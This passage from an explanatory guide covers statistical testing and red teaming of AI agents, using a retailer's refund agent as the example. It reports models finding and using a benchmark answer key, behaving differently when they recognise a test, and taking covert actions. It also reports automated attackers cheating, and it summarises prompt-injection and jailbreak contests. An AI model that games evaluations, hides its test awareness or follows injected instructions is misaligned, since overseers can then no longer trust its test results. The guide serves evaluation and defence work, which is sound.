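Failures of different severity also need separate counts. Under the current definition, a leaked first name and a leaked address both count as a disclosure, though a leaked address can get someone killed. If the retailer limits address disclosures to 1 in a million conversations, it would need 3 million conversations without one to show that the agent meets the limit, which would cost £300,000. It would probably be cheaper to stop the agent from seeing addresses. Milder failures are easier to bound. If the agent makes 40 wrongful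 refund promises in the 300,000 conversations, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1 in 5,800, which is within the hazard log's limit of 1 in 2,000.

### Test items that fail together

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test sets often violate this assumption. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misinterprets a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong. Accounting for this tripled the standard error. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. In MGSM, a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in ten languages, the same correction nearly doubled the standard error.

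The retailer would have this problem if it produced its 300,000 conversations by rewording 3,000 old chats a hundred times each. If disclosures depend on the situation and hardly on the wording, it has in effect tested only 3,000 conversations, and its bound is 1 in 1,000. The right bound is probably between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. A test without failures can't show how strongly failures cluster, so the cautious choice is to count situations.

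Repeating the same conversation helps even less, because it reduces only the noise from the model's randomness and adds no new situations to the sample. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty varies evenly, asking each question four times halves the variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of it.

Items can also affect each other directly. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), each AI character answered a series of prompts in one conversation. One character called the scenarios a "lightning round", and the characters increasingly suspected that somebody was testing them as the session went on. The retailer should start every test conversation in a fresh session.

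### How small rates add up

A failure rate per conversation means little without the number of conversations. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the probability of at least one failure in *n* uses as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to 1 − e^(−*np*). At a failure rate of 0.1%, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 conversations is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

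If the disclosure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 conversations and the retailer handles 50,000 conversations a day, the chance of at least one disclosure is 39% on any given day and 97% in any given week. Its managers should know this before they approve the limit, because otherwise the first disclosure will look like proof that the test was wrong.

### Failures too rare to test for

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, applied this arithmetic to flight-control software. A typical requirement was a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and a single failure is not nearly enough for a reliable estimate.

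Engineers had hoped to do better with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six recorded stages of debugging. They extrapolated that the program would meet the requirement once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Testers find the frequent faults first, so each later fix improves the program less.

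They also derived a simple limit for the best case, in which testing finds no failures. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must therefore first watch the program run that long without failing.

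Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three again, with 3 divided by the rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths occur, the developer needs about 96 of them to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

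A large fleet in public service can cover 275 million miles much faster, but by then someone has already made the decision that the test was meant to inform. The cars and their use must also stay the same throughout. In a mailing-list exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini repeated that the conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence.

Testers can run thousands of copies of a text-based AI system faster than real time, an advantage over cars and aircraft. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month in use, and testers could run ten inputs a second, even the one-in-a-billion requirement would take just 16 days to test. This speed makes the retailer's 300,000 conversations feasible. But Butler and Finelli added that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. A frontier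 developer would need 3 billion conversations without catastrophic help to show that its model gives such help in fewer than 1 in a billion, and a person or program able to recognise such help would have to check each one.

### What earlier evidence can add

Before testing a new version of the agent, the retailer may already have evidence about its reliability, such as an older version's clean record, the supplier's good reputation, and a design that removes some causes of failure. Bayesian statistics provides a way to combine this evidence with test results. In one simple method, the earlier evidence counts as *b* clean conversations, and after *n* more the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(*b* + *n*). A bound of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires 300,000 clean conversations in total. If the old version had 200,000 clean test conversations and all of them count toward the new version,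 the new one needs only 100,000 more. If half of them count, it needs 200,000.

The difficulty is justifying *b*. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, so nobody can calculate how much of an old record a new version inherits. They also considered a company whose development method has succeeded in all *n* of its projects. With no other information, the probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten projects, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure.

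For very rare failures, confidence in a system has to come almost entirely from what people believed before testing it. In one example, someone who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe it has that chance before testing starts. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety software but also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

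Evidence about causes is more useful to the retailer than evidence about reputation. If the order tool can open only orders in the logged-in account, the agent cannot look up the sister's address and disclose it, whatever the model does. The retailer still has to test the tool, but it is ordinary software with a narrow function. Conversation tests can then focus on the other ways the address could be disclosed, such as clerks pasting text into the wrong chat.

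### When to test again

A test result applies to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse a bad fix can make a program. Strictly, every change resets the count of clean conversations to zero. With a prompt change every week, full tests would cost the retailer £1.6 million a year, so it needs a rule for when a smaller test will do.

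| Change | What it may affect | What the retailer runs |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Any behaviour | The full 300,000 conversations |
| The retailer edits the prompt | Usually a narrow range, occasionally anything | 30,000 conversations on both the old and the new version |
| The agent gets a new tool or permission | New ways to disclose data | A new hazard analysis, then the full test with conversations that use the tool |
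| A new group of customers gains access | The population behind the sample | A new sample from that group |
| Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Customers' habits; unannounced updates | The full test every six months |

The smaller test shows whether the edit made things worse. It can't re-establish the original claim, because 30,000 conversations without a failure support only a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000. Miller recommends comparing two versions question by question on the same test, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. If the two versions' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference without adding questions. It also produces a list of the conversations that used to work and now fail, which someone should read even if the total hasn't changed. Small differences in the total are often noise. According to *evalci*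 (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

Frequent testing creates false alarms, which staff soon learn to ignore. If the retailer compares versions every week using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes.

Checking results repeatedly can also let a bad agent pass. Suppose the retailer runs 300,000 conversations and finds one disclosure. The agent has failed, but the retailer extends the test to 474,000 conversations, where one disclosure is acceptable, and after a second disclosure extends it to 630,000, where two are acceptable. Each of these tests is sound if the retailer chooses it in advance. But an agent exactly at the limit now has three chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5%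 to about 9%. If the retailer kept extending the test indefinitely, the agent would eventually pass.

A sequential test lets the retailer check the results as often as it likes. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version during the Second World War. The retailer picks a rate it would be happy with, say 1 in a million, and a rate it must rule out, 1 in 100,000. After each conversation, it calculates how many times more likely the results so far are under the good rate than under the bad one. This ratio starts at 1. Every clean conversation raises it slightly, and every disclosure divides it by ten. The agent passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 1/20.

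If the agent's true rate is 1 in 100,000, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 in a fair game. He has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however often he counts his money. Allowing for repeated checks makes the test slightly longer, as a run with no disclosures takes about 333,000 conversations instead of 300,000. Each disclosure adds about 256,000. Two disclosures within the first 179,000 conversations end the test with a failure, so the rest need not be run. Rates measured in live use need the same correction, because people look at them every day.

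### Tests that measure the wrong thing

All these calculations assume that conversations recorded as clean really were clean and that the agent had a fair chance to fail. A model may have seen the test items during training. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test in which a model must find a security flaw in a piece of code. The model may remember the flaw from its training data or, if it wasn't there, find the answer online. Cutting off the internet prevents the lookup but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers are online.

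In March 2026 Anthropic reported a more elaborate case, which Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) discuss in *The Evaluation Differential*. While working on BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the odd precision of the questions that they came from a benchmark. It guessed which one, found the answer key and used it. Keeping the test items private would have left no key to find, but the model could still have guessed what they were for.

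A test can also become too easy. If every version of the agent passes the same 2,000 conversations, the retailer can no longer use the test to tell which version is better, and even a perfect score only rules out failure rates above 1 in 667. The retailer should replace old items with samples from recent traffic and hide some of the items from its engineers.

Tests can miss dangerous capabilities because of weak elicitation, meaning that testers did too little to bring out what the model can do. Testers might use a clumsy prompt, leave out tools that real users would have, or give up early. Ten failed attempts at a task rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above 26%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will probably fail all ten, but someone who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed at least once.

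Nobody will read 300,000 conversations, so the retailer uses another AI model, the grader, to look for disclosures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. To check the grader, the retailer can plant 200 known disclosures among the transcripts and count how many it catches. If it catches 180, or 90%, the Wilson interval puts its true detection rate at 85% or more. To support the same bound, the test then needs about 353,000 conversations with no disclosures found, instead of 300,000. Planted disclosures may be easier to spot than real ones, so even 353,000 is somewhat optimistic. The grader will also raise false alarms. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would wrongly flag 300 of the original 300,000 conversations, which a person can read in a few days.

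### Models that behave differently under test

More troublingly, the agent may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release, partly for this reason. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a model's internal representations, which found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. They also cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested.

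Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as the rate of a behaviour under test minus its rate in use. Suppose a developer accepts a model if it schemes in at most 10% of cases, and the test finds 5%. If other evidence suggests that the model schemes 20 percentage points more often in use, its rate in use is 25% and it should have failed. An average across settings cannot reveal this difference. A model that behaves well in every test-like setting and badly in every other setting averages 50% good behaviour over an equal mix of the two, the same as a model that behaves well half the time in every setting.

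A model may also react to who seems to be asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this with Claude in *user awareness in frontier models*, which the non-profit lab Transluce published in August 2026. They told Claude who its user was through an email address and a short memory file. They used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. For each of four tasks, Claude saw the same 100 or so items under every identity. The tasks were to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a borderline harmful request.

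With well-known people in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problem. It graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. It reasoned before answering 4 points more often on the dilemmas and 10 points more often on the borderline requests. Its average refusal rate did not change. Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident on the dilemmas and 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest effects.

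Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, a statistically significant drop in 16. Older models often mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised her, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of cases. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3% of cases, but their behaviour still shifted.

These are small effects on models' descriptions of themselves and on their grading, and the study did not measure performance in critical work. The team also chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped others that had not, so the results do not show how common such shifts are. When it repeated the full comparison on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the effects went in similar directions, but Askell ranked only 45th. Still, a shift of one percentage point is a thousand times the retailer's limit. If its testers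 log in with staff accounts, their 300,000 conversations may be weak evidence of how the system behaves with customers.

Researchers have proposed several remedies, each with a weakness. The easiest is a better prompt. Zhong and colleagues found that telling the model to be objective, or that the answer it was grading came from another AI, narrowed the gap but did not close it. Three of four detailed grading guides closed the gap, but the longest did not.

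Developers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI figures on two Claude versions. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases and its predecessor in 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor.

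Researchers might be able to detect from a model's internal activity whether it recognizes a test. To check this, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of detection methods that used no information about the sign's meaning. None could reliably predict when the sign would appear, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues. However, the sign is an imperfect label. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers, while the original model had explicitly written in 14% that it was being evaluated.

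The retailer could make its tests resemble real use by including ordinary customer accounts and real transcripts. But replaying a transcript means presenting the agent with text it didn't write as if it had, and models sometimes notice. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected inserted text that went against its preferences in 9–35% of cases, with no false positives.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that auditors can't anticipate new problems by sampling real interactions. Both spoke to Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). Steinhardt's objection is a good reason not to rely on sampling alone, but tests that the model identifies as tests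 also do little to predict new problems.

Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest measuring the difference and limiting the claim accordingly. Their protocol, TRACE, runs the same tasks in settings that look like tests and settings that look like real use. The retailer would need hundreds of thousands of conversations in each setting to compare disclosure rates, so it should compare something more frequent, such as how often the agent asks for proof that an order belongs to the customer. If the agent asks in 92% of cases in an obvious test and 85% in a disguised one, the clean result from the obvious test no longer supports the limit of 1 in 100,000. If the rates are equal, the retailer can be somewhat more confident, unless the agent also recognised the disguised test as a test.

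## Red teaming as a planned search for failures

The retailer's 300,000 test conversations resemble what ordinary customers write, but some people will deliberately write something else. A red team plays the part of these people and searches for inputs that make the agent fail, even if customers would rarely type them by chance.

The share of attacks that succeed therefore doesn't measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use. Suppose a tester finds a message that gets a stranger's address out of the agent in one of five tries. If one conversation in a million contains this message, it adds one disclosure per 5 million conversations, far below the retailer's limit. If the message spreads on a forum and turns up in one conversation in a thousand, it adds one per 5,000, or twenty times the limit. The red team can find the message but can't say how many people will use it. Estimating the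 level of risk from its results requires further assumptions, which belong in the safety case.

### The adversary, the resources and the rules

Microsoft's AI red team starts from a possible harm and works backwards to the people who could cause it (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025). If the harm is the disclosure of a customer's address, the retailer might list a violent former husband who knows the customer's name and date of birth, a fraudster with a thousand stolen logins, and a seller who hides instructions in a product description that the agent reads. The seller's attack is an *indirect prompt injection*, in which the attacker plants text where the agent will come across it rather than messaging the agent directly.

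The list should also include people who mean no harm, such as the woman who asked about her sister's parcel. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker forces it. Their team also poses as users in distress.

The testers then need roughly the time, tools and knowledge that the adversary would have. The former husband has a phone and a free weekend, but he has never seen the agent's instructions. The fraudster may have months. Since the retailer can't wait that long, it can make up for the missing time by showing its testers the instructions and the list of tools, and record that it did so. Testers who get too much help find attacks that no outsider could carry out. Automated attackers are also prone to producing such attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model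 that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. The attacking model may alter only a single tool reply or a limited set of unprivileged files, and automatic checks reject any attack that goes further. Without these limits, such agents learn to cheat by editing things that a real attacker couldn't touch.

Rewards influence what testers look for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* describes testers with little time who kept attacking the same subject because it was easy. If the retailer pays for every success, it will probably receive many versions of the same attack. It could instead pay only for the first success of each kind, and pay more for an address than for a first name. The rules should also specify what is off limits, such as real customers' accounts, and let testers stop when the material gets too disturbing.

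### Defining and grading success

Before the first attack, everyone has to agree on what counts as a success. The retailer already has a definition of a disclosure. Success is harder to define for a general-purpose model because the model can comply with a dangerous request and still give a useless answer. Testers of Anthropic's safeguards against weapons-related requests had to find a single method that worked on a whole set of such requests. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an answer counted only if it scored at least half as many points on a prepared marking scheme as the answer from a model without safeguards.

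A loose definition of a successful attack can change the result a great deal. In the contest behind *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), attackers won 4,277 of 18,422 battles, or 23%. Excluding wins caused by infrastructure faults, they won 3,439, or 19%, and the spread between the defenders shrank from 44.7 to 29.4 percentage points. The test prompts can also be flawed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that a well-known set of "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities, only one clearly did.

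The grader should not be told which version of the agent produced an answer, who attacked it, or whether the tester thinks the attack worked. Even a blind grader can make one system look safer than another, because it may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each of two systems succeed and the grader is right in 80% of cases on both. If the grader recognises 90% of the successful attacks on the first system but also counts 30% of the failed attacks as successes, it will report a success rate of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the second system, it will report 46%. The retailer should therefore have people check a sample of the grader's decisions separately for each version of the agent.

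Using several graders can help if they make different mistakes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI models from different companies agreed. Letting testers appeal to a human expert helps less than it seems to, because testers have no reason to appeal when a grader wrongly counts a failed attack as a success.

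### Reproducing, fixing and retesting

An attack that worked once may not work again. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran successful attacks from a public contest on the same models, and many failed. The retailer should rerun each successful attack perhaps 100 times in fresh conversations. If the attack works 12 times, its success rate is probably between 7% and 20%. An attack that works once in 100 tries is still a finding, since an attacker can also try 100 times.

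Red teaming most easily goes wrong at the next step, when the engineers fix the weakness. Suppose the team found 40 working attacks of eight kinds. If the engineers see all 40, they can block those attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. Wallace and colleagues warn that models trained on a limited set of attacks quickly overfit to their patterns. So before the engineers see any attacks, the retailer sets aside two of the eight kinds, ten attacks in total. If none of the other 30 works after the fix but seven of the ten do, the engineers have mostly just blocked the particular attacks they saw. Once the engineers have seen the ten, the retailer needs new ones for the next round.

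After an agent is repaired, a person or program that can adapt has to attack it afresh. Replaying old attacks is not enough, even if the engineers have never seen them. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, fixed templates such as ciphers and role-play succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts against each of three models. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of the 7,826 harmful requests, depending on the model.

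A fix can also cause new problems, such as making the agent refuse to discuss any address, including the customer's own. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of breaking and fixing, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 models. The aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker, since they don't expect the rounds to produce an unbreakable system.

### Who should attack

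| Red team | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house experts | Salaries | The whole system, including ordinary software, but only what colleagues think of | Moderate, if they keep good notes |
| Domain specialists | High per hour | Deep in one field, such as medicine or weapons | Low: few people, much personal judgement |
| Public contest | Prizes, a platform and many model runs | Very varied people, who drift towards easy targets | Moderate: the setting can stay the same, but the crowd changes |
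| Standing bounty | Mostly payments for results | Whatever outsiders find worth their time | Low: often nobody knows how hard people tried |
| Automated attacker | High to build, low per attempt | Thousands of variations on the goals people give it | High, if the attacker and its settings stay fixed |

Microsoft's in-house red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple methods often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepted images usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the same requests were written across an image. The most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses, some unrelated to AI. In one video application, the team found an outdated software component that could have given an attacker access to internal resources,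 a flaw that a contest offering only a chat window would miss.

Specialists are needed mainly because other people can't judge the model's answers. Microsoft's team found AI graders good enough for recognising hate speech but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Specialists also tend to get more time. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* compared six exercises from the early years of chatbots. Crowdworkers and visitors to live events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two exercises that relied on experts lasted six or seven months before the model's release. The companies seldom said what the experts cost.

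A bounty looks cheap because the developer pays mainly for success. OpenAI now offers up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). But if no reports arrive, the developer can't tell whether 500 people failed or nobody tried. Anthropic addressed this problem by paying participants $50 for each survey they filled in about their hours. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company invited 405 of 800 applicants, and that about 183 took part and worked an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

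Automated attackers have improved quickly. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and it succeeded in far more of them than the human participants had. This comparison needs care, because contest entrants range from experts to beginners and a program's attempts cost far less than a person's, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out. GPT-Red also found working attacks against every earlier model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and took over a real vending machine run by an AI. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, its most robust model at the time.

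Low cost also makes it possible to repeat tests. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs by AI attackers against the same deliberately weak target. The most consistent attacker broke the target completely in 85% of its runs, so a single run by that attacker would fall short of a complete break about one time in seven. At 30 to 60 cents a run, 100 runs cost at most $60.

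People still have to decide what the program should look for. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that programs generally did better on challenges that needed systematic search, while people sometimes did better on those that needed a new idea. The retailer could run an automated attacker on every new version of its agent and hire people once or twice a year to think of attacks the program hasn't tried.

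### The Gray Swan contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a website called the Arena where people win money for making AI models break their rules. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, and more than 62,000 succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that every model repeatedly broke its rules for every type of forbidden behaviour. Instructions hidden in documents and other outside data worked 27.1% of the time, and direct requests worked 5.7% of the time. The organisers hid the models' names and awarded $171,800 in prizes for the most, the fastest and the first successes. The prizes came to less than $3 per success, not counting the cost of running the platform and the models.

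Dividing this contest's successes by its attempts gives an overall success rate of about 3.4%, but the published average is 12.7% because it counts user sessions instead of attempts.

A second contest, in late 2025, dealt only with indirect prompt injection. An attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. Dziemian and colleagues counted 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack on Opus succeeded in 13 of its 37 scenarios, or 35%, which matters more than the 0.5% rate to a company that uses the model in one of those scenarios.

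Neither figure measures how often such attacks succeed in the real world. Participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that use a single planted text. An attacker who can watch the agent's response and try something else might do better.

The contest also showed that an attack's success on other models depends on which model it first beat. In the follow-up test, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. If the retailer develops its attacks on a cheap model to save money, it will learn very little from their failure against a stronger one.

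Gray Swan now repeats the contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October the company opened its largest round so far, with $300,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), which includes an interview with chief executive Matt Fredrikson, reports that in the first Arena contest, in September 2024, clever participants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. The best attacker in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have since become much more robust, and attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. If successes become rarer in future rounds, the success rate alone won't show whether the models improved or the best attackers left.

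### Two hundred hours without a success

Suppose the retailer hires ten testers, who each attack the refund agent for 20 hours without success. If successes arrive at a constant rate per hour, the rule of three applies to hours as it does to conversations. With 200 hours of testing, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3/200, or one success per 67 hours. The managers might conclude that an attacker would need at least 67 hours on average, and that few people would bother.

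This calculation treats all hours alike, so it gives the same answer for ten people who work 20 hours each, one person who works 200, and 200 people who work one. But attackers learn as they work. Suppose it takes 30 hours to understand how the agent's tools fit together, and that anyone who understands this finds a way in within ten more. The ten testers would all have failed because they stopped after 20 hours, but an attacker who spent a 40-hour week on the agent would succeed.

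Wallace and colleagues measured this kind of learning in automated attackers. One attacker could see the target's responses and revise its attack, while another made the same number of independent attempts. The first succeeded more often, and its lead tended to grow with the number of attempts.

The testers may also share their ideas. If all ten start with the same list of known tricks, they largely repeat one search. Real attackers share too, and after one of them posts a working method, the next may need only a few minutes. In the late 2025 contest, successes against several models began to climb faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing a good strategy. Over the whole contest, however, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. A constant success rate may be a fair assumption for hundreds of people attacking dozens of scenarios, but it is a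 poor one for ten people who have yet to break a single agent.

Differences in skill between testers further increase the chance that red teaming misses a failure. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked across several scenarios with almost no changes, and four of the five each came from a single participant. Suppose one tester in 20 is skilled enough to break the agent once every ten hours on average, and the others never can. Ten randomly chosen testers with 20 hours each will then find nothing about 64% of the time, mostly because the group includes no skilled tester.

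The retailer should therefore report what happened, including who the testers were, how long each worked and what they knew about the agent, and present the 67 hours only as the result of an assumption. It can also let its two best testers continue to 100 hours. Before the exercise, it can plant a known weakness in the test copy. If nobody finds it, their failure to find other weaknesses is little evidence that there are none.

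### Why two red teams get different results

Bengio and colleagues report that a red team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly change what the team finds. They add that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low, especially if the team had little access or few resources.

The effect of instructions is the best measured of these. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, such as length, examples and definitions of harm. They then produced 45 versions of the instructions from five real exercises and had the same AI model use them to carry out 22,500 attacks on five target models. When the instructions contained examples, 21.7% of attacks succeeded, compared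 with 14.4% when they did not. Definitions of harm lowered the success rate, from 18.7% without them to 15.1% with them. Asking for "physical harm" worked against GLM-5.2 in 13.9% of cases, but asking more specifically for loss of life worked in only about 5%, apparently because the model has stronger safeguards against it.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the instructions given to attackers matter nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical change of target model shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.31, and a typical change in the area of harm shifted them by 1.24. The second result is not very surprising, since people who look for different harms will find different amounts of them. The effects of examples and definitions are uncertain because both came with the five original texts, and other features of those texts may explain the effects. The attackers were AI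 models, and people might respond differently to the same instructions. Still, two companies that both report "a 15% success rate" may have asked their testers for different things.

The number of attempts can matter even more. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The new attack counted as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the older one got a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They also repeated harmful requests 50 times each, with no special technique, on the model Llama 2 with its randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was harmful. The best of 17 special techniques in another study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

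Some published results don't repeat at all. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) lists success rates as high as 98% from earlier research on agents that operate a computer. All 40 of its own attempts to reproduce several of the best-known techniques on newer models failed. By the usual calculation, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The newer models are probably harder to attack, but the attempts also used fixed, hand-written versions of the techniques. In the study of Anthropic's models, fixed attacks also failed almost every time, while adaptive ones did not. A failed reproduction may therefore mean that the weakness is gone, or only that this particular attack no longer exploits it.

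### "Security theater" and attempts at a standard

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and colleagues, 2024) argued that governments and companies were offering red teaming as an answer to almost every worry about AI, although nobody agreed on what it was, who should do it or what to report afterwards. It warned that using red teaming as a cure for every possible risk would "verge on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. In the six exercises the paper compared, testers found problems with every model, but no company decided against releasing one. The companies published examples of what had gone wrong for only three of the exercises and did not give the full cost of any. Feffer and colleagues could see only what companies had made public. They did not consider the exercises useless, because each had found harmful behaviour that more systematic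 methods seemed to have missed.

They proposed a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, including which version of the model is under attack, how much risk is acceptable, and who must fix what the testers find. Others have since worked on parts of the problem:

- Anthropic's testers largely followed the same protocol in 2026 as in 2025, which makes it easier to compare one generation of safeguards with the next.
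- Chouldechova and colleagues want every success rate to come with a precise definition of what it measures and with the grader's error rates for each system.
- Feffer and colleagues want developers to publish their instructions or, where this would help attackers, to describe them along the thirteen dimensions.
- Public bodies have organised exercises of their own. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an American pilot with 457 enrolled participants and a Singaporean one that looked for cultural and linguistic bias in nine countries.

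These are separate efforts, and developers can ignore all of them. Their aims also conflict. Comparing results over time requires the same scenarios each year, but attackers and models change so quickly that Gray Swan designs new ones for every round. A developer probably needs a fixed set of scenarios for comparison and a fresh set for finding new weaknesses.

Better procedures address the complaint that nobody can interpret the results, but not the complaint that the results change nothing, because a company can run a repeatable exercise and release the model regardless of what it finds. The retailer can guard against this by writing down, before the testers start, which findings would delay the launch and who has the power to delay it.

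## Monitoring a system in use through logs and indicators

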